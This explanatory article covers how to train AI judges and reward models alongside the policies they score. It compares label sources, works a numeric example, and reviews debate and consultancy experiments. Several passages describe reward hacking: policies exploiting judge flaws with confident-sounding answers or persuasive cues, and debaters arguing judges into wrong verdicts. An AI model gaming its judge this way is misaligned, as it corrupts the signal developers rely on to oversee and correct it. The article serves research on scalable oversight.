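# What a judge should learn from when it is trained alongside the AI models it judges

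## What it means to train a judge alongside the models it judges

Developers train AI models partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the person or model that scores its attempts is the judge. Often the judge stays the same throughout training, but in some designs developers keep training the judge while the policy trains against it. They then need a second source of labels to show which of the judge's scores were right. The choice of source matters because the judge learns to agree with its labels even when they are wrong.

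### Why training uses judges

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. But most useful work has some quality that no program measures. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives the example of a coding agent. Users want code that other programmers can maintain, and passing the tests does not show that the code is maintainable. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging.) Writing quality and open-ended research have no automatic check at all.

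People could grade the attempts instead, and at small scale they do, but training usually produces too many for people to grade them all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this sort of training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it "prohibitively expensive" for a person to score everything. They instead collected human comparisons on less than 1% of the policy's behaviour and fit a model to predict what the person would have thought of the rest. Attempts have also grown longer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt can now reach millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

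Graders may also lack competence, and hiring more of them does not fix this. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that graders who cannot tell true answers from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. The same is true when the grader is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers will use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. The judge will then usually be weaker than the policy it scores.

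### The training loop

The trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches at random. Over many episodes it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so has earned more points. The points are its reward, and its rule for choosing an action at each temperature is its policy. For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, the action is a whole answer, and the reward is usually a single number for that answer. That number comes from a judge and may be wrong, while the thermostat's points depend on the actual temperature.

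With a judge that also learns, the loop runs like this:

1. The policy takes a prompt and writes one or several answers.
2. The judge reads the prompt and the answers and scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so that higher-scoring answers become more probable. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.
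4. A label arrives for some of the answers, from a source that the designers have chosen, and the algorithm changes the judge's parameters to bring its scores closer to the label.

Then the loop begins again with a slightly different policy and judge. A co-trained judge goes through all four steps, while a frozen judge takes part only in the first three and its parameters stay fixed throughout the policy's training. The training signal is the source of the labels in step 4. It goes to the judge, whereas the reward goes from the judge to the policy.

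Many judges are reward models: networks that take a prompt and an answer and return a number. (Where the output is a verdict of right or wrong, researchers more often call the judge a verifier.) The usual way to train a reward model is on pairs of answers, with a label that names the better one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the two scores into a probability:

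P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the judge scores A at 3 and B at 1, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave the labelled winner. If A is the labelled winner, this loss is 0.13 and the judge hardly changes. If B is the labelled winner, the loss is 2.13 and the update moves the two scores closer together. Enough such labels reverse their order. The loss is calculated the same way whether the label came from an answer key or from the judge's own earlier verdict.

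Designs differ in how often step 4 happens. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and refitted the reward model simultaneously, with each process feeding the next. Wolf and colleagues study iterated RLHF (repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback), which updates the judge less often. Each round draws new pairs of on-policy answers (answers written by the current version of the policy), collects preferences on them, trains a reward model on those preferences, and only then resumes training the policy. The reward model starts every round from the same initial checkpoint, so "updating the judge" can mean training a replacement on newer data.

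Training a judge does not by itself make it co-trained. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a judge to verify the work of agents that operate a computer, rewarding it when its verdict matches the result of an automatic check. They then freeze the judge's parameters before using it to train an agent. A judge can also change without anyone intending it. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) examine image generators that score their own pictures with part of the same network. If the scoring part shares trainable parameters with the generating part, every update to the generator also changes the judge, without using any labels.

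### Why anyone updates the judge

As the policy learns, the judge has to score answers that are less and less like those it was trained on. The policy also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, because an undeserved high score reinforces behaviour just as strongly as a deserved one. This leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Lambert mentions models that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that get high scores from the reward model but don't help anyone.

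*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds that a frozen judge limits how far the policy can improve, even if the policy never exploits the judge's flaws. Once the policy's answers are good enough that the judge can no longer tell better ones from worse, further scores carry no information.

Not everyone thinks updating the reward model is the best remedy. Updating changes the reward during training, so Christiano and colleagues preferred training algorithms that tolerate such changes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will expose its flaws unless designers add something to the process. They add an opponent who argues back. Kenton and colleagues think this is more likely than updating the reward model to keep working as models grow more capable, because the policy itself then helps the judge.

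### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving a model an opponent. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider every destination, because the debate has narrowed to a point that a person can settle. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given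 setting. Because they expected human time to run short, they also suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decisions.

Later versions often give the two sides different jobs. In Kenton and colleagues' version, Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a language model votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, and Bob's purpose is to make the reward more accurate.

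Consultancy is the comparison case for debate. One model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions, but no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time so that the judge cannot simply trust it. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, with an adviser who is sometimes deliberately misleading. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate and consultancy with answer-only judging, in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no arguments.

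Debate, consultancy and answer-only judging determine what the judge reads before it gives a score, but not what it learns from afterwards. The judge of a debate might be frozen, train on an answer key, or train on the winners it has declared, and the debate transcripts could look the same in each case.

### Where the judge's labels come from

| Training signal | Who or what decides the label | Can the truth contradict the judge? |
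|---|---|---|
| Known answers | An answer key that existed before training | Yes, wherever the key is right |
| Automatic checks | A program that tests the result | Yes, on whatever the program tests |
| Late real-world outcomes | Later events, such as whether a forecast came true | Yes, but only after a wait |
| Fresh human labels | People who assess the current policy's answers | Yes, where those people can recognise the truth |
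| The judge's own verdicts | The judge | No |
| Agreement among answers | The majority among several answers to one question | Only when the majority is right |
| Game results | The rules of the game, or whoever names the winner | Only if something besides the judge's opinion ties winning to being right |

An answer key and an automatic check both give ground truth, a label determined by the facts of the question. An answer key covers only questions that somebody has already solved. An automatic check can handle new work, but it may check too little, as when bad code passes its tests.

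Fresh human labels provide a real check on the judge because a person can overrule it. But a label is still an opinion, and if the person and the judge both accept the same fluent wrong answer, the label confirms the mistake.

When a judge learns from its own verdicts, nothing else can overrule them. In the self-rewarding methods that Chu and colleagues describe, the judge scores several answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones become the "better" and "worse" answers of a training pair. They accept that this can work but warn that it may reinforce the judge's biases. Using majority agreement among the policy's answers is less circular, because the majority may well disagree with the judge, and it takes few resources. But if the policy makes the same error in most of its answers, the label is wrong too, and nothing inside the training loop will reveal it.

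Games vary the most in whether their results depend on the judge. In Go, the rules determine the score, so a novice can tell which of two experts won. In a debate, the winner is whichever side the judge picked, so a judge that trains on "who won" is training on its own verdicts. Chu and colleagues avoid this by taking labels from the roles in their game. One model learns to set difficult tasks and another learns to answer them. When both attempt the same task, the answerer's response is labeled as better. Answers that the models assemble from easier subtasks are also labeled as better than answers written in one go. Neither label depends on the judge's scores, but both assume that one kind of response tends to be better, so the label for any particular pair may be wrong.

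### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is any part of the training signal that depends on the truth regardless of the judge's verdicts. One way to find one is to suppose that the judge confidently accepts a wrong answer, and check whether any label in the training loop would contradict the judge because the answer is wrong. An answer key would provide such a label, but the judge's own verdicts would not.

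Researchers use "anchor" more loosely than this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls a rule-based correctness check a "stable anchor" because the judge's biases cannot influence it, but that check supplies part of the policy's reward. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the anchor is a set of already ranked answers. The evaluator trains on both the current policy's answers and this ranked set, with an adjustable weight on the ranked set. How far the set ties the evaluator to the truth therefore depends on how good the ranking was. Chen and Pan use scores from outside image-rating models that share no parameters with the generator. Those scores are independent of the judge, so the judge's errors cannot affect them, but they are learned estimates of what people like in a picture and can themselves be wrong. An anchor in the strict sense must be independent of the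 judge, but independence alone is not enough.

An anchor need not cover every label, and on many tasks it cannot. Kenton and colleagues warn that subjective questions lack an "objective truth anchor", and that a judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from reasoning that only sounds plausible on such questions. They chose mathematics so they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, which they kept out of the main training runs. Researchers can use a held-out audit like this, a check against ground truth that neither judge nor policy ever trains on, to detect that a judge has gone wrong. The audit doesn't correct the judge, because none of its labels enter step 4 of the loop.

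## What each training signal makes a judge learn: an example with numbers

Given enough labels, a judge's score for each kind of answer it can tell apart settles at the fraction of those answers labelled correct. If the labels come from an answer key, this is the fraction that are correct, whereas if they come from a person, it is the fraction that person accepts, which may be different.

### Where the scores settle

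Take a judge that reads one answer and returns q, its probability that the label will be "correct". Let y be 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". The log loss is

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with "correct" in place of "A is better". *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that neural networks are often trained with this loss, where it is called cross-entropy.

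Now collect all the answers that look identical to the judge. They must all get the same score, even if their labels differ. If a fraction a of them carry the label "correct", the average loss is −[a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q)], and its slope as q changes is

(q − a) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below a and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = a. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this proof for a single yes-or-no event. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states the version that applies to a judge, where the best prediction is the probability of the label given the input. If 80% of the labels are "correct", exaggerating the score from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.93.

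The value of a depends on what the judge can see, because that determines which answers fall into the same group. It also depends on the policy, because the average covers the answers that the current policy writes. Whether the answers are true affects a only through the labels.

### When the labels come from the judge itself

Suppose the judge labels its own training data by drawing "correct" with probability q. Then a equals q, and the slope is zero whatever q is. Every judge is therefore a fixed point, which training leaves unchanged on average, whether the judge is excellent or accepts only wrong answers. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) likewise point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a classifier trained on its own probabilities already minimises its own loss.

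Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) derive the result for a language model that trains on its own answers in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. The expected gradient is the gradient of the sum of all the model's probabilities, which is always 1, so the expected gradient is zero. In a single run where the model trained once on each exact sample, its entropy (a measure of its uncertainty) stayed flat over four rounds, moving from 0.292 to 0.296. In their standard set-up, where they cut off unlikely words during sampling and trained the model on every answer twice, entropy fell by 60%.

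A judge may instead train on the verdicts its own scores imply. A score of 0.9 becomes the label "correct", so a is 1 and training raises the score, while a score of 0.3 becomes "wrong", so a is 0 and training lowers it. Neither score crosses 0.5, so the judge keeps the same verdicts and becomes more certain of them. Kumar and colleagues show that scaling up a classifier's scores can reach the lowest possible loss without changing any prediction.

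Kumar and colleagues' result has an exception when the model is regularised, meaning that it is restricted in how freely it can fit its labels. Regularisation can force the model to change some verdicts, occasionally for the better. They trained a classifier on labelled school photographs from 1905 to 1935, then had it label photographs from later decades in steps and trained it on those labels at each step. It reached 84% accuracy on photographs from around 1970 with regularisation and 77% without. This worked because the original labels were true and the photographs changed slowly, so most of the classifier's own labels were right at each step. They also construct cases in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

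### A thousand answers

A constructed example shows how much the choice of labels can matter. A policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. The judge sees two features of each answer:

- A persuasive cue, such as a confident tone, appears on 80% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones. It is almost worthless as evidence.
- A real check, such as putting the result back into the original equation, succeeds for 60% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Among correct answers it succeeds equally often with and without the cue, and the same is true among wrong answers.

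Of the 600 correct answers, 480 have the cue, and 60% of those, or 288, pass the check. Of the 400 wrong answers, 300 have the cue and 30 of those pass. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| What the judge sees | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, check passed | 288 | 30 | 0.91 |
| Cue, check failed | 192 | 270 | 0.42 |
| No cue, check passed | 72 | 10 | 0.88 |
| No cue, check failed | 48 | 90 | 0.35 |

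The judge accepts an answer if its score is above 0.5.

**Labels from the truth.** The judge's scores settle at the shares in the last column. It accepts answers that pass the check and rejects the rest, so it is right on 288 + 270 + 72 + 90 = 720 answers. No judge that sees only these two features can do better, because this one already gives the verdict that is right for most answers in each group. It still rejects 240 correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate).

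**Labels from a person.** The labeller passes every correct answer, half of the wrong answers with the cue, and a tenth of the wrong answers without it. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula for what a judge learns from such labels. When the labeller never fails a correct answer, it reduces to

share labelled correct = share correct + (rate of passing wrong answers × share wrong)

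The score for answers with the cue and a failed check becomes 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71, so the judge now accepts all 462 of them, although 270 are wrong. The other three scores become 0.95, 0.89 and 0.41, which doesn't change their verdicts. The judge is right on 288 + 192 + 72 + 90 = 642 answers.

**Labels from the judge's own verdicts.** This judge starts out giving 0.9 to every answer with the cue and 0.3 to every answer without it, whatever the result of the check. Training on its own verdicts pushes these scores towards 1 and 0, so it keeps accepting the 780 answers with the cue, of which 480 are correct, and rejecting the 220 without it, of which 100 are wrong. It judges 580 answers correctly, fewer than the 600 it would get right by accepting everything. The result of the check is always in its input, but no label depends on that result, so training doesn't teach the judge to use it.

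| Labels from | Right verdicts | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 720 | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| The person | 642 | 552 | 310 | 77.5% |
| The judge's own verdicts | 580 | 480 | 300 | 75% |

When the cue is absent, the person's labels teach the judge to accept answers that pass the check and reject those that fail. Its false-positive rate is still slightly higher than the self-trained judge's, but it scores better overall because it accepts 72 more correct answers.

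### Why a good labeller can train a poor judge

The labeller in the example is right on 840 of the 1,000 answers, and the judge trained on those labels is right on 642. The labeller can tell some wrong answers from correct ones within a group, but the judge can't tell the answers in a group apart, so it has to give them all the same verdict. Once the labeller's mistakes push "correct" past half of the labels in a group, the judge marks every wrong answer in that group as correct.

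Label noise leaves the best verdicts unchanged if and only if, for every input, the label that was more likely without the noise is still more likely with it. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls such noise class-preserving. Here, only answers with the cue and a failed check violate this condition. Of those 462 answers, 192 are correct, so "correct" becomes the majority label once the labeller marks just 40 of the 270 wrong ones as correct, or about 15%.

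A less accurate labeller than the one in the main example could train a better judge. Suppose someone mislabels a random 30% of all answers, correct and wrong alike, and so is right on only 700. The judge's four scores then settle at 0.66, 0.47, 0.65 and 0.44. These are on the same sides of 0.5 as the true shares, so the judge is right on 720 answers. Menon and colleagues prove that, in general, errors do not change the best verdicts if they are equally likely whichever label of an input is true and their probability is below one half. The errors in the main example do damage because they all favour acceptance and are concentrated on answers with the cue.

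More labels of the same kind would not help, because the judge would only settle closer to 0.71. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) study label errors whose frequency depends on both the input and its true label. They conclude that learning from such noisy labels also requires some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

A developer who tested the judges only against the same person's labels would choose the worse one. The judge trained on those labels agrees with 784 of them, while the judge trained on the truth agrees with only 592.

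### Two meanings of "game outcome"

Designers sometimes propose training the judge on which model won a game between models. In the example, the judge could then give 580 right verdicts or 720, depending on who or what decides the winner.

The outcome of a debate is the judge's own verdict. If the self-trained judge picks the winner of a debate about each of the 1,000 answers and still goes by the cue, the labels are the same as before. Instructing the judge to reward the truth does not change this. Under the judge's prompt that Brown-Cohen and Kenton use, Alice wins if her original final answer is correct, but a language model decides whether it is. The judge must also mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, and the judge decides which results are advanced, so a correct answer can lose.

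The judge's mistakes also cause the debaters to make mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses debaters who receive only the judge's verdict after each round and never the true label. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels, some methods make about k extra mistakes, plus a smaller term, when k labels are corrupted. For the debate setting, the paper constructs problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is right, but where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

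If fixed rules or a program decide the winner, the outcome doesn't depend on the judge. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is trained on outcomes of this kind. Irving and colleagues describe it as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Its network outputs the probabilities of the possible moves, which serve as a policy, and an estimate of the game's result, which serves as a judge. Both train together. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the rules score each final position as −1, 0 or +1 and that training moves the estimate towards that score. Training uses squared error, which is also lowest when the prediction equals the average label. If the network makes a confident but mistaken estimate, the result contradicts it when the game ends.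 The average is over games at the program's present strength, so the network learns how its own games tend to end, which may differ from the result of perfect play.

A program's ruling is reliable only if the program is. In *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new two-player games, and the game engine's result becomes the reward for the models that play them. The code that assigns rewards stays fixed, so the game-writing model cannot alter it. A second model from a different family independently implements the same written rules, and Li and colleagues discard any game if the two versions produce different outcomes. Even with these safeguards, the engine's result establishes only who won the game.

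### Limited capacity, sampling noise and a changing policy

The judge in the example can give each of the four groups its own score, but a real judge may lack the capacity to do so. If it could read only the cue, even with true labels it would learn to score answers 0.62 with the cue and 0.55 without it. It would accept every answer and be right on 600 of them. Menon and colleagues also assume a judge that can represent any scoring rule, and they note that their result about random errors may fail for a more restricted one.

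The example also assumes enough labels for the scores to settle, whereas each training update uses only a sample. Among answers with the cue and a failed check, 42% are correct, but in a random sample of 25 of them, the correct ones are in the majority about one time in five. Later samples correct this sampling error if the labels are true, but not if the judge draws labels from its own probabilities, because the error has already shifted the scores that produce the next labels. The expected gradient is zero, so there is no steady push in one direction, but random movement can still accumulate. If the judge refits its score to a finite sample of its own labels in every round, the score moves randomly until it reaches 0 or 1, after which every label agrees with it.

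The example's largest simplification is that the policy stays the same. Suppose the policy improves until 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, while the cue and the check stay as common as before among correct answers and among wrong ones. Now 65% of the answers that have the cue but fail the check are correct. The old truth-trained judge would still reject these answers and would be right on 660 of the 1,000. If it were retrained on true labels from the new policy, it would accept everything and be right on 800. Its false-positive rate would then be 100%, so a judge can give many right verdicts without rejecting a single wrong answer. Its scores would still rank answers that pass the check above those that fail it, so they could still guide the policy.

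The policy may also learn to raise its scores without improving its answers. The self-trained judge adds at least 0.6 to the score of any answer with the cue, and nothing for passing the check. The judge trained on the truth adds at most 0.07 for the cue and about 0.5 for passing the check. Suppose the policy then puts the cue on all 1,000 answers, and 600 are still correct. Retraining on true labels gives scores of 0.9 for a passed check and 0.4 for a failed one, and the judge is still right about 720 answers. Retraining on fresh labels from the same person gives 0.95 and 0.70, so that judge accepts every answer, including all 400 wrong ones, as does the self-trained judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured a similar rise in false positives, while accuracy stayed flat, when a language model trained on its own judgments.

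## Debate judges trained on known correct answers

A judge trained on known correct answers has true labels, but in a debate it reads arguments written to win a particular verdict. Since 2023, researchers have trained debate judges this way in text, video and images. In 2026, Google DeepMind ran a large debate experiment with a frozen judge, one that was not updated during the experiment, and comparing it with the trained judges helps show what the labels add.

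### Anthropic's hidden-passage debates

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters and a judge at the same time. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and Radhakrishnan cut the answer choices from four to two. Only the debaters could read the passages.

One model, a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, argued for both answers. It wrote each argument without seeing the other, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with an opponent over several rounds. It also marked its quotations, and a program checked each one against the passage. The judge had instructions to trust only quotations that matched.

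The judge gave its verdict by choosing "A" or "B". A language model gives each candidate word a raw score, called a logit, before picking one, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two logits into a probability. If the judge's logit for A was 2 higher than for B, the argument for A earned a reward of 2 and the argument for B earned −2. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 raised the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98 but doubled the reward, so a debater that had already convinced the judge still gained by making it more confident. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a preference model, which scores the general quality of a response, but later found it unnecessary.

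The correct answer was used only to train the judge and played no part in the debater's reward. On a random share of the debates, the judge read the question, the choices and both arguments, and supervised training raised the probability it gave to the correct choice. A debater that persuaded the judge to pick a wrong answer earned a high reward, but the same debate could be used to train the judge to resist that argument.

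Training used 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan held back another 500 for validation. A "blind judge" saw the same training questions and learned from the same answer key, but never read any arguments. Accuracy on the 500 validation questions was:

| Training step | Judge that reads the debate | Blind judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
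| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The debating judge's gain comes from the arguments, not from better guessing based on the questions and choices alone. Some answers can be guessed that way, since the blind judge does better than a coin flip, and a judge could improve at it by, for instance, learning how question-writers tend to phrase a correct option. But the blind judge had the same chance to learn this and didn't. Better debating doesn't explain the gain either, because each figure averages over weaker and stronger versions of the debater, always matched against an equal.

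The control does not show which feature of the arguments the judge learned to use. The judge may have become better at deciding whether a quotation supports a claim, or it may have learned how this one model writes when it has to defend a wrong answer, which would help little against a different debater. The gain is also modest, at about 23 more correct verdicts in 500. With that many questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, though testing every judge on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

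Stronger debaters did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. This may be why Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), cite the Anthropic work as showing that training debaters did not significantly improve accuracy. Their own judge learned from human verdicts. In the Anthropic work, accuracy fell sharply when one side argued much better than the other, although the judge from step 50 did better in such mismatches than earlier judges. Radhakrishnan proposed freezing the trained judge and trying it on a new task as a next step.

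### Giving the judge the arguments it will face

Anthropic's judge learned from current debates because the debater and the judge trained in one loop. When developers train them separately, the judge can easily practise on the wrong arguments. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that decides whether YouTube videos are scams. A prosecution and a defence argue from the same frames and text, and a judge rules on the transcript. GPT-5.5 drafted the labels, and human annotators checked and corrected them.

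Wang and colleagues trained the judge on debates written by GPT-5.5, debates written by trained debaters and some videos with no debate, always with the reference label as its target. The debater learned by imitating GPT-5.5's arguments, but its style was different, so a judge trained only on GPT-5.5's arguments would have been unprepared for it. The debater's arguments about videos it had trained on might also have differed from its arguments about new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore split the training videos in two, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater write debates about the half it had not seen.

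They tested the result on 1,324 new videos. The table gives results for judges built on Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model. "Look-alikes" are harmless videos with some feature typical of scams, such as a gift-card giveaway. The last column is the share of initially correct verdicts that flipped when the judge read one misleading argument based on real evidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | Look-alikes flagged as scams | Verdicts flipped |
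|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.3% | 34.8% | 8.5% |
| Trained on labels without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| Trained on labels with debates | 93.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Most of the accuracy came from the labels alone. But the judge trained on labels without debates was easier to mislead than the untrained judge, because its training never paired a true label with a persuasive false argument. On a second base model, GLM-4.1V, labels alone instead cut the share of flipped verdicts from 57.6% to 12.2%, and adding debates cut it further to 4.4%.

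The debate-trained judge kept some of the benefit when it had no debate to read, flagging 6.1% of the look-alikes compared with 7.6% for the judge that never saw debates. The test was milder than Anthropic's in one respect, because the debater never trained to win over this judge and GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments for both training and the test. The low flip rate therefore applies to a familiar kind of argument, and it might be higher against a debater that keeps looking for new ones.

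### Image debates with frozen and trained judges

A 2026 image experiment put the judge under much harsher pressure and compared frozen judges with trained ones. It extends a demonstration in Irving and colleagues' original proposal. It uses three collections of images, of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs, each with ten classes. A grid divides every image into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, sees only four of them.

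The first agent sees the whole image and names a class. In consultancy it also chooses the four cells that make its claim look best. In the simplest form of debate it chooses two cells, and then an opponent chooses two more to lower the judge's score for that class. When the judge is in training, each round goes like this:

1. The judge's current parameters determine how it would score any claim and any set of cells.
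2. The agents search for their best moves against that judge. In consultancy the agent compares 1,296 sets of four cells. In a two-turn debate the first agent considers 36 pairs and the opponent considers 36 replies to each, which also makes 1,296.
3. The judge looks at the four chosen cells and, in the main version, at the claimed class. It then gives a probability to each of the ten classes.
4. The judge takes one gradient step towards the true class. This changes its scores, so the agents face a new game on the next image.

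The agents are search procedures with no parameters, so they adapt to each new judge at once. Only the judge learns, and the loop amounts to ordinary gradient descent on a single loss. The experimenters saw no instability. *My personal research agenda version 1*, a post describing an earlier form of the same game, had warned that retraining a judge during debate might cause some. The image results don't rule this out for language models, because a debater that learns gradually may lag behind the judge, and the two could keep adjusting to each other without settling.

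The frozen judge had trained on randomly chosen cells and then never changed. The next table shows selection accuracy, which is how often the first agent named the true class. The experimenters treat it as the main measure because people would use the agent's answer once training is over. The clothing images are a harder version, altered to remove the simplest statistical differences between classes.

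| Images | Judge | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Frozen | 90.44% | 95.25% | +4.81 |
| Digits | Trained on the true class | 94.42% | 93.37% | −1.05 |
| Altered clothing | Frozen | 50.62% | 73.30% | +22.68 |
| Altered clothing | Trained on the true class | 75.46% | 75.36% | −0.10 |

With the frozen judge, debate beat consultancy on all six image sets (each collection in its original and altered forms), by 4.8 to 22.9 points. With trained judges that saw the claim, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. The largest lead was about one point, on the colour photographs, and the experimenters estimate that it was not statistically significant. *My personal research agenda version 1* had reported roughly 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy on the digits and took this as support for debate, but that lead disappears when the judge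 is trained.

The opponent seems to have protected the frozen judge from its own weaknesses. A consultant that can choose any cells can find the rare combination that makes this particular network mistake a shirt for a coat. If nobody selects the cells and the frozen judge's scores are averaged over all 58,905 possible sets of four, the result on the altered clothing is 72.50%, almost as good as debate and far better than consultancy. The consultant's claims also became more accurate on all six datasets when it searched less thoroughly. A trained judge has already seen the misleading combinations labelled with the true class, so it has less need of an opponent's protection.

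The trained judge in the table also differs from the frozen judge in that it sees the claimed class, has a different network and is paired with agents that search only a sample of the possible moves. Comparing consultancy with debate within a row is therefore more reliable than comparing one row with another.

These judges learned mostly to believe the first agent, and their accuracy was within a fraction of a percentage point of the agent's. Accepting a false claim raises the judge's loss, so the judge learns to mark claims down when the visible cells contradict them. The agent then does better by naming the true class, whereas it could claim anything to a judge that believed everything. The judge still accepts false claims that four visible cells cannot expose. A classifier that sees the whole altered clothing image is right 97% of the time, about 21 percentage points above either protocol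 with a trained judge.

Theory gives some independent reason not to expect debate to always work best. Lechner and colleagues show that for some learning problems, the best way to use a judge is not adversarial debate.

### True labels for the wrong question

The image experiments also included a judge that output only its confidence that the first agent's claim was correct. It trained on accurate labels of whether the claim was correct, while the first agent tried to raise that confidence and the opponent tried to lower it. The judge's loss fell steadily, but selection accuracy collapsed. Ten of the thirteen judges ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, about what random guessing gives with ten classes. The best of the other three reached 20.4%.

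The likely cause is that these labels carry little information when the claim is wrong. Suppose an image shows a 7 and the agent claims a 3. A judge trained on the true class learns that those cells belong to a 7, while one trained on whether the claim was right learns only that 3 was wrong. The agent always claims the class with the highest score, so it keeps finding classes that the judge overrates, and each "wrong" label pushes another score down. Once all ten classes have about the same low score, the agent gains nothing by naming the true one.

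At that point the judge is well calibrated but useless for training the agent. If one claim in ten is right and the judge gives every claim a probability of 0.1, its average log loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by always answering 0.5. Its scores have settled at the share of correct claims, as log loss predicts, and because every claim gets the same score, the agent gets no training signal. A developer who watched only the judge's loss would have thought the training was going well.

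Training on labels of whether a claim is correct sometimes works. In a side experiment to their maths debates, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it did reasonably well on new problems. The model that wrote the solutions was frozen, so it did not learn to write the kinds of solutions the classifier overrated. It also solved many of the problems, so the classifier saw plenty of both correct and incorrect solutions.

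The researchers who ran the image experiments advise training the judge on exactly what the debate should produce, which in their game is a probability for each possible answer. This is easy with ten classes, but they say they do not know how to do it when the answer is one of a thousand integers, let alone for a free-form question. As one option, they suggest having the judge give a probability for each debater's answer and rewarding it for ending up with the right one.

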